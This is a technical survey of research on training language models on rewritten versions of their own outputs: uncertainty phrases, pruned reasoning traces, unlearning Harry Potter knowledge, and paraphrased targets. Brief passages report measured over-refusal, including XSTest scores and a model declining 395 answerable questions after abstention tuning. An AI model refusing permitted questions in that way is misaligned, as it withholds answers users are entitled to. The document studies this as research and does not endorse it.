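A refusal rule attaches one phrase to one kind of prompt. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, the method of Eikema and colleagues, adds a phrase to every answer and chooses it by how consistent the model is. The text comes from the model that later trains on it, and the rule works as follows:

1. Sample ten answers to a question from the model.
2. Divide each answer into separate claims. (For the trivia questions in the experiments, the researchers skipped this step, because at least 98% of the answers made only one claim.)
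3. For each claim, calculate the share of the other nine answers that do not contradict it. A smaller model trained to detect contradictions makes the comparisons.
4. Look up that share in a table of nine phrases, based on research into how people interpret such words. The table runs from "It is impossible", for a share of 10% or less, through "It is possible", for 40% to 55%, to "It is certain", for more than 90%.
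5. Add the phrase to the answer.

A program can append a stock phrase as a separate sentence, or a second model can work it into the answer, as in "It is very likely that Woody Allen directed *Anything Else*". The rule has no access to correct answers. Eikema and colleagues applied both methods to 5,654 questions from PopQA, a difficult trivia dataset, and trained three models that already followed instructions.

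They scored the results for faithfulness, which measures how well the strength of the wording matches the model's consistency. A perfect match would score 1, and wording unrelated to consistency would score 0.5.

| Version of the model | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Original, with a prompt that asks for expressions of doubt | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
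| Trained with appended phrases | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Trained with woven-in phrases | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The models learned roughly when to use each phrase, rather than taking the simple shortcut of using one phrase for everything. The 13-billion-parameter model also scored similarly on two other trivia datasets that it had not trained on. In the woven-in version, that model called its answer impossible or almost impossible for 54% of the PopQA questions and certain for only 2%. The original model answered only about 24% of those questions correctly, so low confidence was reasonable for many of them.

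Appended phrases worked less well than woven-in ones, and for Tülu they were no better than prompting the model to express doubt. Eikema and colleagues suggest that woven-in phrases are more natural and so easier to learn. Some of the difference may also come from how the answers read, because a judge has to decide how confident a name followed by "It is impossible" sounds. Of the appended answers with a faithfulness score below 0.5, 72% had one of the two lowest-confidence phrases, compared with 48% of all appended answers.

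Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points in OLMo 2 13B, the only model for which the paper reports the change. The largest drop was on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, where accuracy fell from 44.7% to 41.1% with appended phrases. Appended phrases preserved accuracy no better than woven-in phrases, although the analysis of the loss suggests that a phrase at the end should disturb the answer least. They did shift the model's mix of answers by less than a change of prompt did. The accuracy measure is also generous, because a response counts as correct if the right name appears anywhere in it, even if the model calls that answer impossible.

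The method measures agreement among the model's answers, so a model that makes the same mistake ten times out of ten is trained to output that mistake with a phrase expressing certainty. Choosing different phrases can't fix this.

### Marking the doubtful parts of a longer answer

A trivia answer usually makes one claim, so one stock phrase can cover all of it. A biography or a solution to a mathematics problem may be partly right and partly wrong. Three methods handle such answers differently, and how much useful content they lose depends mainly on whether they replace text with the phrase or add the phrase to the text.

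*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) describes a rule for shortening answers that contain errors. A pretrained model answers each training question after seeing four examples. Llama3-405B, a larger model, then compares the answer with a reference solution and finds the first wrong step. The rule replaces that step and everything after it with "Unsure from here". In biographies, where one fact rarely depends on another, the rule deletes the false facts and uses the phrase only if nothing true is left. The developer can make the model more cautious by applying the rule to a less accurate answer chosen from several samples.

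The rewriter here has access to the correct answer, which the trained model will lack. By Robert and Qader's test, the rule is safe only if the model can identify from the question and its own work where it is likely to go wrong. The results suggest it often can. After the researchers trained Llama3-70B on a mixture of biographies, mathematics, medical questions and programming, 87% of the steps and facts in its answers were correct, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers.

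The tradeoff was a large loss of completeness, the proportion of a full answer that the model gives correctly. The size of the loss is unclear because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Average completeness is 25% in the results section and 51% in the introduction, while according to the abstract the model kept 53% of the completeness that ordinary fine-tuning achieved.

Much of the useful information is in where the rule cuts an answer. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines correctness and completeness, Llama3-8B scored 0.35 on mathematics with HALT, 0.30 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.08 when reference answers were trimmed at random by the same average amount. On medical questions, where the model was already right about two thirds of the time, the three methods scored about the same. An older method, which trains a model either to answer in full or to decline altogether, scored 0.12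 on mathematics and 0.05 on programming, compared with 0.35 on both for HALT. A rule that replaces the whole answer discards the good steps in a solution that has one bad step near the end.

In another version of HALT, the rule labelled the doubtful steps "Uncertain" and left them in place. When the labels were ignored, the answers were about as complete as those from ordinary fine-tuning. Removing the labelled steps improved correctness about as much as the original rule did. This is good evidence that deleting steps, rather than expressing doubt, caused the loss of completeness. However, the biography prompts in the training data include an instruction to write "Unsure from here" if the model does not know how to continue. A model trained on them may have learned to follow that instruction, and might use the phrase less readily without it.

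Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) also left the original answer unchanged in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*. Their method, UNIT, adds a list of doubtful claims to the end of answers written by people, so only the measure of doubt comes from the model. For each claim, UNIT compares the probability the model gives to words that would contradict the claim with the probability it gives to words that would preserve its meaning. It then lists the quarter of claims with the most doubt under a fixed heading. If an answer has more than ten such claims, UNIT replaces the list with one sentence expressing doubt about most of the answer. If it has none, UNIT adds a sentence expressing confidence.

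After training Llama-3.1-8B on various mixtures of two datasets, Wu and colleagues found no significant change in the helpfulness or truthfulness of the answers themselves. The one bad result among the individual comparisons came from using only the smaller dataset, in which the rule had changed just 171 examples. The share of true claims in one test fell from 77% to 68%. When they deleted the doubtful claims from the training answers, the trained model became more truthful but less helpful.

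The lists reflected the model's doubt much better than they reflected actual errors. Wu and colleagues scored them by averaging the share of doubtful claims that the model listed and the share of other claims that it left out, so guessing would score 50%. When trained on the whole of the larger dataset, the model scored about 70%. When the lists were scored the same way for picking out false claims, the results ranged from 50.5% to 54.7% across all the mixtures. Even the underlying measure of doubt, with the best possible threshold, reached only about 62%. The model had learned from its training data to base the list on a particular measure of doubt, which was a poor guide to error. A reader who checked only the listed claims would miss many mistakes. As with HALT, the training prompts included an instruction to produce the list.

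*LoGU* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaced false claims in a model's own long answers with statements of uncertainty. GPT-4o divided the answers into claims, checked them against Wikipedia or search results, and rewrote false ones according to ten patterns. For example, a wrong date of birth became a statement that the model was unsure when the person was born. To keep the answers readable, the rule limited the proportion of such statements and removed the remaining false claims from the answers.

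After SFT on this data, the average biography from Mistral-7B-Instruct had 11.4 false claims, down from 27.9. True claims also fell, from 17.7 to 13.6, even though the rule had never removed a true claim. Only 3.8 admissions of doubt replaced the missing claims. Most of the missing errors were dropped without an admission, as they had been in the training data, so a reader could not tell that the model had left anything out. The limit on admissions does seem sensible, because human raters found answers more helpful when the rule's target was 20% than when it was 60%.

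In the LoGU experiments, Yang and colleagues also tested whether the model had learned to recognize what it didn't know or only to sound unsure. They trained Llama3-8B-Instruct on rewritten answers from Mistral, which makes different mistakes. When Llama then expressed doubt about a fact in a biography, it did lack that fact 69.6% of the time, compared with 69.7% after training on its own rewritten answers, so using its own errors gave no benefit here. But its definite claims were less accurate after training on Mistral's answers, with 46.8% true, compared with 58.5% after training on its own answers and 51.9% for the original model.

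### Fixed wording or misleading associations?

These experiments favour the view that a phrase does harm mainly because of the examples it is paired with in training, and less because its wording is fixed. If fixed wording were the main problem, varying it should remove most of the harm. Kim and Kim tried this by replacing the standard apology with 15 refusals in different styles, from formal to sympathetic. Llama's score on XSTest rose from 0.39 to 0.55, halfway to the 0.71 it reached without any refusal. Mistral recovered about half of the gap, Qwen about a fifth, and Gemma none of it. All 15 refusals still appeared only with the safety examples, so the models could learn the same crude trigger with more ways to express it. Variety also made Mistral less safe, raising its compliance with harmful AdvBench requests to 10%, from 1% with the standard apology.

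Wording mattered even less when the phrases matched the model's confidence. Eikema and colleagues repeated their experiment with nine new phrases, from "highly improbable" to "definite", and then with a random mixture of the new and original phrases. Both versions scored 0.80 for faithfulness, compared with 0.78 for the original set. The original phrases were as fixed as any stock apology, and every target contained one, but the choice of phrase gave the model accurate information about its own answers.

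This comparison is imperfect because the two studies differ in their models, tasks and sources of text. A better test would add "Thank you for asking!" to all 1,280 of Kim and Kim's training answers, both ordinary and safety-related. The phrase would then be unrelated to whether a request was harmful and, if the analysis of the loss is right, would have little effect on refusals. Kim and Kim don't report running this test. Until someone does, the case against fixed wording as the main cause is strong but indirect.

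The association cannot be the whole explanation, because the apology's position evidently matters too. Moving the apology from the beginning of the answer to the end raised Llama's XSTest score by 0.21, even though the apology was still attached to the same prompts.

The effect also depends on what the phrase replaces. Many developers train models to abstain by replacing an entire answer with something like "I don't know". *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that such training can leave a model too cautious or still inventing facts, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that abstaining transfers poorly to new subjects. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), a test of when models should decline to answer from retrieved documents, the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model fell from 49.1% to 22.7% after fine-tuning to abstain. The fine-tuned model declined 395 answerable questions,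 43.2% of which the original model had answered correctly.

More specific refusals may reduce this drawback, much as reasons that named the action did for Kim and Kim. *Abstain-R1* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward a model for pointing out what information a question lacks, and reports that the model abstained better while still performing well on questions it could answer. *DeclineCraft* tested the same model and found that it declined more of the questions it should have declined, but also attempted fewer of those that had answers. Part of the change came from the prompt template used in training, because the original model also became more cautious when given that template.

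## Deleting steps, doubts and names from the model's text

A reader can usually remove an added phrase but, by the data processing inequality, cannot recover lost information from a shortened answer alone. Developers delete text mostly to save money. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens of working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer, and much of it looks repetitive. A program can cut steps that match a pattern or score low on some measure of importance, or the model can leave something out as it writes.

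In the answer about the train, the model wrote "Ninety-five minutes is an hour and 35 minutes" before it wrote "16:15". Every token a model writes depends on the text so far, so the model may have needed this conversion to get the arrival time right, even though it is of little use to the user. If a rule deletes the sentence, the target is still correct, but a model trained on many such targets has to produce the arrival time without first writing out the conversion.

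### Reasoning with the doubt left out

*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* tested the effect of training models on reasoning without expressions of doubt, such as "Wait, is that correct?". The researchers gave five models mathematics problems with the added instruction "Proceed directly without expressing uncertainty or doubt within the reasoning steps." For each model, they kept 800 traces that reached the correct answer and fine-tuned the model on them. They then tested each fine-tuned model on AIME24, the 30 problems of a 2024 American competition for strong high-school students.

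DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, a small model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, fell from 50.0% to 30.0%. The 32-billion-parameter version fell from 80.0% to 43.3%, or from 24 problems to 13. Three Qwen models with no special training in reasoning also got worse, from starting scores of only 13% to 17%. Every training target was correct and came from the model itself, so by the usual arguments for self-generated data, this fine-tuning should have been fairly safe.

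The experiment has no comparison model trained on 800 ordinary traces, so fine-tuning itself could have caused some of the loss. The models also wrote new traces under a prompt, rather than having words deleted from finished ones. These new traces may have differed from ordinary ones in other ways, such as how often the models went back to an earlier step. Keeping only the problems that a model could solve in this style probably favoured easy ones too.

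Other results in the same paper suggest that expressing doubt helps the models. The researchers cut off failed attempts by two Qwen models, inserted a short expression of doubt, and let the models continue. About 15% of the attempts then reached the right answer, although the inserted words did not identify any error. Some attempts also recovered when the models resumed from the same point without the inserted words, but almost none did when the cut came 90% of the way through. In another test, the researchers blocked two distilled models from writing nine words such as "wait" and "maybe". Accuracy fell by around 10%, even though the models sometimes found other ways to express doubt.

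Most individual doubts are nevertheless unnecessary. When four reasoning models questioned a step with no visible error, their reasoning had gone wrong only 24% of the time on average. An editor who judged each doubt separately would cut about three out of four and appear to be right. The remaining doubts matter because they catch mistakes that cause no contradiction, and the model cannot predict which doubts those will be.

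The paper's explanation is that a model's uncertainty cannot influence its later reasoning until the model puts it into words. This seems too strong, because later computations in the network can also draw on its internal states at earlier tokens. Still, a check naturally follows a written doubt. The paper also gives a proof that occasional doubts are enough to bring uncertainty down to a given level. Suppose uncertainty about the answer starts at H₀, and at each step the model expresses doubt with probability at least ρ, which lowers the uncertainty by at least δ. The expected number of steps until uncertainty falls to a level η is then at most (H₀ − η)/(ρδ). But the proof assumes the disputed point, that each expression of doubt helps by some minimum amount, so the paper's case depends on the experiments.

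### Solutions written with the answer in view

*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* reports a better-controlled experiment by several of the same researchers. They first had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solve 100 problems that it usually got wrong. Without help, it was right 30% of the time and wrote an average of 13,054 tokens, including 182.5 uses of ten words that often signal doubt. With a full correct solution in its prompt, it was right 98% of the time, and the averages fell to 1,873 tokens and 8.8 such words.

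They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct traces of each kind. The table shows its percentage accuracy on four sets of competition problems.

| Version of the model | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
| Trained on traces written without help | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| Trained on traces written with the solution in view | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

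Training on the unaided traces changed little, so fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers cannot explain the collapse in the last row. A filter for correct answers would have kept nearly all of the harmful guided traces and removed most of the unaided ones.

Training on correct solutions can make a model worse at recovering from mistakes, because the loss covers the reasoning steps as well as the final answer. Traces written with the solution already known contain few failed attempts, so they give the model almost no practice in noticing that an approach has failed. The model still makes mistakes on new problems, but now it continues with the failed approach.

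It is harder to say how much of the damage came from the missing doubt. On the 100 problems, the guided traces had 95% fewer words of doubt, but they were also 86% shorter, so calculations and abandoned attempts were missing too. To isolate the effect of doubt, the researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and penalised the ten words, even in correct solutions. The answers became shorter and less accurate. Accuracy fell less than when a copy of the model with access to the solution acted as teacher, possibly because the word list missed some expressions of doubt or because other missing content mattered too.

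A weaker hint left the model's style almost intact. When the prompt contained only the short write-up at the end of a solution, not the long reasoning before it, the model was right 78% of the time and still wrote 12,036 tokens on average, with 159.8 words of doubt. The researchers did not use these traces for SFT. In their self-distillation experiments, giving the teacher only the write-up reduced the loss of accuracy but did not eliminate it.

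### Pruning a trace and training on pruned traces

Pruning removes parts of a finished trace. Researchers sometimes give the pruned trace to a model and ask for the final answer, to test whether the remaining text still supports that answer. Training a model on pruned traces is a harder test because the model then has to solve new problems in the shortened style.

In *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) did both with traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Their rule is almost purely mechanical. A program splits a trace into steps at the blank lines and calculates the entropy of each step from the probabilities the model assigned while writing it. It then replaces the 80% of steps that have the lowest entropy with a "skip" marker.

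The idea is that a predictable step carries little information. For a step S and a final answer A, Li and colleagues prove that

I(S; A | all other steps) ≤ H(S | earlier steps)

So if a reader already has all the other steps, the information S adds about the answer is at most S's entropy. For a group of steps, the limit is the sum of their entropies, which may be large when the group makes up 80% of the trace.

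The table compares the two uses of the rule, with accuracy in per cent. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems.

| Version | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, full traces | 78.5 | 88.2 | 63.3 | 35.7 |
| Original model, traces pruned before the final answer | 80.8 | 88.2 | 56.7 | 35.7 |
| Model trained on pruned traces | 78.5 | 85.9 | 56.7 | 30.0 |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 79.2 | 85.0 | 57.1 | 33.3 |

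Pruning before the final answer did little harm. The fall on AIME24 was only two problems, and Qwen3-8B scored slightly higher on that test with pruned traces. The deleted steps were mostly short, since removing 80% of the steps saved only 30% to 37% of the tokens on the three harder tests. In a trial on 50 problems, deleting the steps with the highest entropy hurt accuracy immediately, and once more than 40% of those steps were gone, the model did worse than with no reasoning at all. Removing whole steps rather than single tokens also mattered. When the researchers deleted the most predictable tokens one by one, accuracy dropped sharply after 20% of the tokens were gone.

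After training on pruned traces, accuracy on MATH500, the largest of the three harder tests, fell by 2.3 points, whereas pruning at the time of the answer had not changed it. The inequality does not rule out such a drop, because it concerns how much a step adds for someone who already has the later steps, and the model wrote those later steps with the deleted ones in its context. For example, converting 95 minutes to an hour and 35 minutes is nearly certain and so has almost no entropy, but a small model may still need to write it down. The training data are another possible cause, because Li and colleagues excluded pruned examples longer than 4,096 tokens, while the model's AIME24 traces averaged nearly 16,000. They also did not train a comparison model on full traces.

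Even so, these losses are much smaller than those from traces that express no doubt. One likely reason is that a rule that deletes predictable steps would leave many instances of "Wait" and similar words in place. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* found that, in the models that learned well from doubt-filled traces, these words tend to occur where the next token is hard to predict.

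Removing the steps that verify earlier work may even help. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pruning Improve Reasoning?*, trained two small reasoning models on a public collection of about 17,000 long traces, which the models had not written themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro divided each trace into reasoning steps and connecting phrases and worked out which steps depended on which. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 63.0% on five tests after training on traces with every verification step deleted, compared with 57.0% after training on the full traces. The average fell to 41.5% when the researchers kept the verification but deleted the steps that derived the answer, and to 18.1% when they deleted all the steps.

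The gain from deleting verification is less well supported than the losses. The other model, with 8 billion parameters, improved from 57.7% to 62.9%, but more than half of that gain came from AMC23, a test with only 40 problems. When the researchers deleted only some of the verification steps, that model scored between 53.6% and 57.1%, below its original score. Both models' answers were also only 6% to 10% shorter in tokens, so the models may still have been checking their work. If so, the result does not conflict with the evidence that suppressing doubt is harmful.

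When the researchers deleted only the connecting phrases within the verification passages and kept the checks themselves, the 7-billion-parameter model's average fell to 30.4%. Zhao and colleagues describe these phrases as stylistic, which is hard to reconcile with such a large drop. The scores are also oddly uneven, at 2.5% on AMC23 but 77.2% on MATH500. A real loss of mathematical ability should have appeared in both, so the cause may be a fault in how the model presented its answers or how the researchers scored them.

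Yuan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs*, tried to separate useful checks from useless ones. A language model labels each step of a reasoning trace as progress or review. A program then deletes the review steps that lead to fewer than two later steps, along with those in roughly the last tenth of the trace. This cut the average trace from 6,468 tokens to 4,439.

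They first tested whether DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B could answer from a trace they supplied. It was right 98.95% of the time with full traces, 93.70% with pruned ones, and 73.60% with traces truncated to the same length as the pruned ones. Evidently, both what the rule removes and how much it removes matter. However, truncation is a weak baseline because it may have cut the part that stated the answer, and even careful pruning lowered accuracy by about five points.

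Yuan and colleagues then trained the model in three stages: SFT on 3,335 pruned traces from a public dataset, training to prefer the less repetitive of its own correct answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and penalised length. Average accuracy on five tests rose from 59.72% to 60.95%, with 43% fewer tokens. The model also used "wait" and "maybe" less often, so a model can express less doubt without becoming less accurate, at least when training also rewards correct answers. Because of the later stages, the result does not show that SFT on the pruned traces alone would have been harmless.

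The scores in these studies are not directly comparable. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored anywhere from 42.7% to 63.3% on AIME24 before the researchers trained it, depending on how they ran the test, so only the changes within each study mean much.

### Shortening only what the model can already solve

A developer can reduce the risk by rewriting the model's reasoning on only some problems. *Incorporating Self-Rewriting into Large Language Model Reasoning Reinforcement* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this during reinforcement learning. For each problem, the model writes four answers. If any is wrong, it writes four more, and training rewards the correct ones as usual. If all four are right, the model rewrites its reasoning, and training favours the rewrites over the originals.

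The rewriting prompt asks for more organised, coherent and accurate text. It does not ask for brevity, but the typical rewrite was about half as long as the original. About a tenth of the rewrites were longer. The rewriter works only from the model's own reasoning, with no reference solution, so this method avoids the problem of a writer who knows more than the model did.

After Yao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on selectively rewritten versions of its own outputs, its reasoning became 46% shorter and its average accuracy on four tests of mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge rose from 78.2% to 78.8%. When they chose problems for rewriting at random, accuracy fell to 77.9% with half of the problems rewritten and 77.8% with all of them. These differences in accuracy are small and much less clear than the reduction in length. A 1.7-billion-parameter model lost 0.7 points even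 with selective rewriting. Further training shortened the reasoning more but lowered accuracy somewhat.

Selecting problems this way also has a practical advantage. When every answer to a problem is correct, this kind of reinforcement learning has no basis for favoring one over another, so without rewriting, the model would learn nothing from that problem. The model also remains free to explore at length on problems it still gets wrong.

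The experiments with solution-guided teachers in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* also suggest that confident, brief reasoning suits familiar work. Self-distillation had improved accuracy and shortened answers on 2,400 chemistry questions, but these were all of six types, and the test questions came from the same set. To check whether this narrow range explained why the results in mathematics differed, the researchers varied the number of training problems. With 128 or fewer, the model quickly scored highly on those problems, with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, it began to fall behind ordinary reinforcement learning. On unfamiliar competition problems, it did worst after training on the fewest problems, and even after training on the full set it scored below the original model. A developer who tests only on familiar questions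 could therefore see an improvement and miss the loss on unfamiliar ones.

### Names that the model was supposed to forget

Developers sometimes delete material from training text because they want the model to lose it. In an early example, Eldan and Russinovich (*Who's Harry Potter?*, 2023) tried to make Llama-2-7b-chat forget the Harry Potter books by replacing names in the text with generic ones. The method is only similar to rewriting a model's output, because the edited text came from the books, but the training targets were the model's own predictions.

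GPT-4 compiled a dictionary of about 1,500 names and expressions with substitutes, such as "Jon" for Harry and "Skyball" for Quidditch. A program made these substitutions in the Harry Potter books, ran the model on the result, and recorded what it predicted after each token. The researchers then trained the model to make the same predictions when given the original text. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) illustrates the principle with a real person. If a program replaces "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in" with "Paul Marston was born in", the model's next-word prediction contains no information about when Wattenbach was born.

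Eldan and Russinovich also trained a second copy of the model further on the books. Tokens that became more likely in this copy were probably specific to the books, so the researchers lowered their scores in the targets. Substituting names could make the targets inconsistent with the passage, for example by having Harry introduce himself as Jon. To limit this, the researchers left repeat appearances of a name in the same passage out of the loss and made its substitute less likely in the targets.

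After about one hour of computing on a single graphics processor, the probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" had fallen from 22% to almost zero. When asked who Harry Potter was, the model described a British actor, writer and director. Its scores on seven general tests fell by at most 2.3 points. The researchers concluded that they had effectively erased the model's ability to recall the books.

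Later evaluations do not support that conclusion. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, pointed out that the original measure was unusually favourable to this method. GPT-4 had rated how familiar the model's continuations seemed with the books. A continuation needs terms from the books to be rated as familiar, and the training had taught the model to avoid those terms. On short-answer trivia questions about the books, the altered model did slightly better than the original, and on two-option questions it did almost as well. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal states could also identify the right answer to easy questions as accurately as before the model was altered.

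The altered model was still less familiar with the books than the original model when prompted in Spanish or Russian, or with prompts designed to get around its training. But fine-tuning it on 8,000 sentences from the books, about a tenth of their text, brought its familiarity close to the original level. The earlier training had also made it less familiar with related subjects, including English mythology and the making of the films. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) used automatically generated prompts to test models altered by this method and another, and still found knowledge of the books.

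### Which deletions lose something the model needs

Deleting names probably affects a model differently from deleting doubts because the two kinds of content are held in different places. Facts about Harry Potter are stored in the weights, so training on text that omits them mainly teaches the model not to mention them. Reasoning on a hard problem, however, happens largely in the text as the model writes it. A model that stops writing its checks and second attempts does not do them elsewhere, or at least not well enough to make up for the loss.

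The steps that derive an answer are the most dangerous to delete, followed by expressions of doubt on problems the model cannot solve reliably. Repeated checks of a settled answer are the safest to delete, especially on familiar tasks. Predictable steps fall in between, because a model often doesn't need to read them but may still need to write them.

The wording of a model's reasoning matters less than its calculations, but deleting it still does some harm. Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, repeatedly deleted the token whose removal least reduced the probability a model assigned to the remaining reasoning and the answer. On school arithmetic problems, this procedure kept equations and symbols longest and removed pronouns and other referring words early. The researchers then trained weaker models on a stronger model's shortened traces.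 At any given length, these traces were better training data than traces shortened by four other methods of choosing tokens. But the weaker models' accuracy rose steadily as the traces kept more of their tokens, so even well-chosen deletions reduced accuracy.

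## Paraphrasing: what is lost, what is kept and what is passed on unseen

A paraphrase is supposed to keep the content of a text and change only its wording, so it should be safer than deletion. Much of the evidence for paraphrasing comes from a related practice, in which a model restates reference answers that someone else wrote. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, this practice prevented a loss of programming ability. Researchers have since proposed an explanation for such results and tested the practice on more models, with mixed success.

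### Why familiar wording might prevent forgetting

According to the hypothesis behind *MIXSD*, forgetting comes from large corrections to improbable tokens, so the measure of risk is the average loss per target token under the model before training. Paraphrasing lowers that average because the model can predict most of the words in a sentence it wrote itself. It still cannot predict new information, such as the name of the invented town where an invented person lives, however the sentence is worded.

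In the datasets of facts, 27% to 42% of the tokens in the original answers had a loss above 8 nats, meaning the model gave each one a probability below about 1 in 3,000. In new targets that took 30% of their tokens from a copy of the model that had not seen the fact and the rest from a copy that had, the share fell to between 4% and 8%. Yet at least 81% of the distinct improbable tokens from the original answers still appeared somewhere in the new targets, so most of the new information probably survived.

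In *MIXSD*, the closest thing to a simple paraphrase is a target generated entirely by the copy of the model that has the reference answer in its prompt. The table shows average scores, in per cent, on five general tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge. The arithmetic data taught invented operations on digits through worked steps.

| Model and new material | Before training | After training on reference answers | After training on the model's own wording |
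|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, facts | 56.5 | 14.3 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, facts | 82.6 | 43.2 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, facts | 72.2 | 46.1 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, arithmetic | 56.5 | 3.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic | 82.6 | 16.6 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 72.2 | 53.5 | 60.9 |

Training on the model's own wording preserved more ability in five of the six cases, usually by a wide margin. The exception was the smallest model learning facts, which the hypothesis does not explain. The models learned the facts about equally well from either kind of target, but two of the three learned the arithmetic less well from their own wording.

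How much the weights changed does not explain the damage either. Its correlation with forgetting was between 0.02 and 0.34, depending on model size. The direction of the change mattered more. A measure of how much the change fell on the weights that the model's predictions are most sensitive to correlated with forgetting at 0.56 to 0.82.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, that new facts interfere with similar facts the model already stores. They taught models invented facts, such as which country a made-up place is in. When the places had realistic names, the models began to make mistakes about real places, and the mistakes increased sharply with the number of new facts. With random codes as names, the models forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. The models could not have known the answers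 in either case, so the improbability of the targets cannot be the whole cause.

If interference were the main cause, paraphrasing should help little with facts, because a reworded sentence about a made-up Greek town still adds a town that resembles real ones. That prediction fits the result for Qwen3-1.7B but not the large benefit to the two bigger models on the same facts. Both causes may contribute.

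### Restatements by the model and by a larger relative

Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Continually Post-Training Small Models via Synthetic Self-Distillation*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 23 datasets of equal size to see whether forgetting is linked to how far training moves a model's output distribution. The further a dataset moved the distribution, measured by KL divergence, the more the model's scores tended to fall on five tests outside mathematics. The rank correlation between the shift and the change in score was −0.85.

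They then kept the source of the mathematics problems fixed and varied the targets. The model learned the most mathematics and kept most of its programming ability when it trained on its own correct solutions. It did worse with final solutions from DeepSeek's R1 and worst with R1's full reasoning traces. These targets differ in length, content and familiarity, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of wording.

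Small models also paraphrase poorly. When Koh and colleagues had them restate reference answers from a dataset about using software tools, only about 60% of the restatements were accurate, and 8.2% left out the reasoning. The researchers therefore had a somewhat larger model from the same family, Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen2.5-14B, restate each reference answer. A program discarded any restatement whose final answer differed from the original's, and models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters trained on the rest.

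The small models averaged 56.4% on the new skills after training on the 7-billion-parameter rewriter's output, and 52.2% after training on the reference answers. On 14 tests of earlier abilities, their average fell from 42.8% to 41.7% with the rewriter's output and to 40.5% with the reference answers, so restatement roughly halved an already small loss.

Koh and colleagues also had the same 7-billion-parameter model answer the questions without seeing the reference answers, and trained the small models on its answers. Compared with training on restatements, the small models kept their earlier abilities slightly better, by 1.3 points, but scored 8.5 points lower on the new skills. Familiar wording from the larger model was enough to limit forgetting, but the small models needed the content of the reference answers to learn the new material.

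More capable rewriters from other families did not produce better student models. On the tool dataset, Gemma-4-31B preserved the right answer in 99.3% of its restatements and Qwen2.5-14B in 81.8%. The small Qwen models scored 56.0% after training on Gemma's text and 60.1% after training on Qwen2.5-14B's. The filter helps the less accurate rewriter here because it removes wrong final answers that would otherwise have become training targets.

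In all these experiments except the one on small paraphrasers, the rewriter was larger than the student. In *RAFT*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) had three models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters restate reference answers for themselves. The training data covered five subjects, including law, business and science, with about 2,000 questions and answers in each. The table gives scores in per cent, averaged over all models and subjects. MS-Bench has general open-ended questions, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer.

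| Training | Subject questions | MS-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 55.5 | 46.0 |
| Reference answers | 15.0 | 43.3 | 42.7 |
| The model's own restatements | 15.0 | 43.3 | 42.6 |
| Full RAFT method | 18.4 | 50.0 | 45.6 |

Self-restatement alone made no overall difference. The full method did better, but it involves more than restatement. A filter rejects restatements that have drifted from the original, another model merges each remaining one with the reference answer, and several judge models score the merged versions. During training, a second loss keeps the student close to its original behaviour.

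When Li and colleagues trained SmolLM3-3B on the merged answers without the second loss, its accuracy in three subjects was 0.9 to 1.7 points higher than when they trained it on the reference answers. Including the second loss added another 3.3 to 4.9 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from the second loss rather than paraphrasing, and the merging model may account for some of the rest. The paper's headline improvement of 23.2% in subject accuracy is relative and equals about 3.4 points.

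### When a restatement changes the meaning

The filter in RAFT automatically compares the meanings of the original answer and the restatement. A sentence encoder, a model trained to represent texts as lists of numbers, converts them into lists a and b. The filter then calculates the cosine similarity of the lists, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. If the similarity is at least 0.8, the restatement goes on to the merging step. Otherwise the method keeps the original.

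Li and colleagues tested several filter thresholds with SmolLM3-3B on questions about culture. When the filter accepted everything, the model scored 13.3% on those questions and 60.5% on MS-Bench. At a threshold of 0.8, it scored 19.7% and 65.0%. At 1.0, which rejects almost every restatement, it scored 13.1% and 55.0%.

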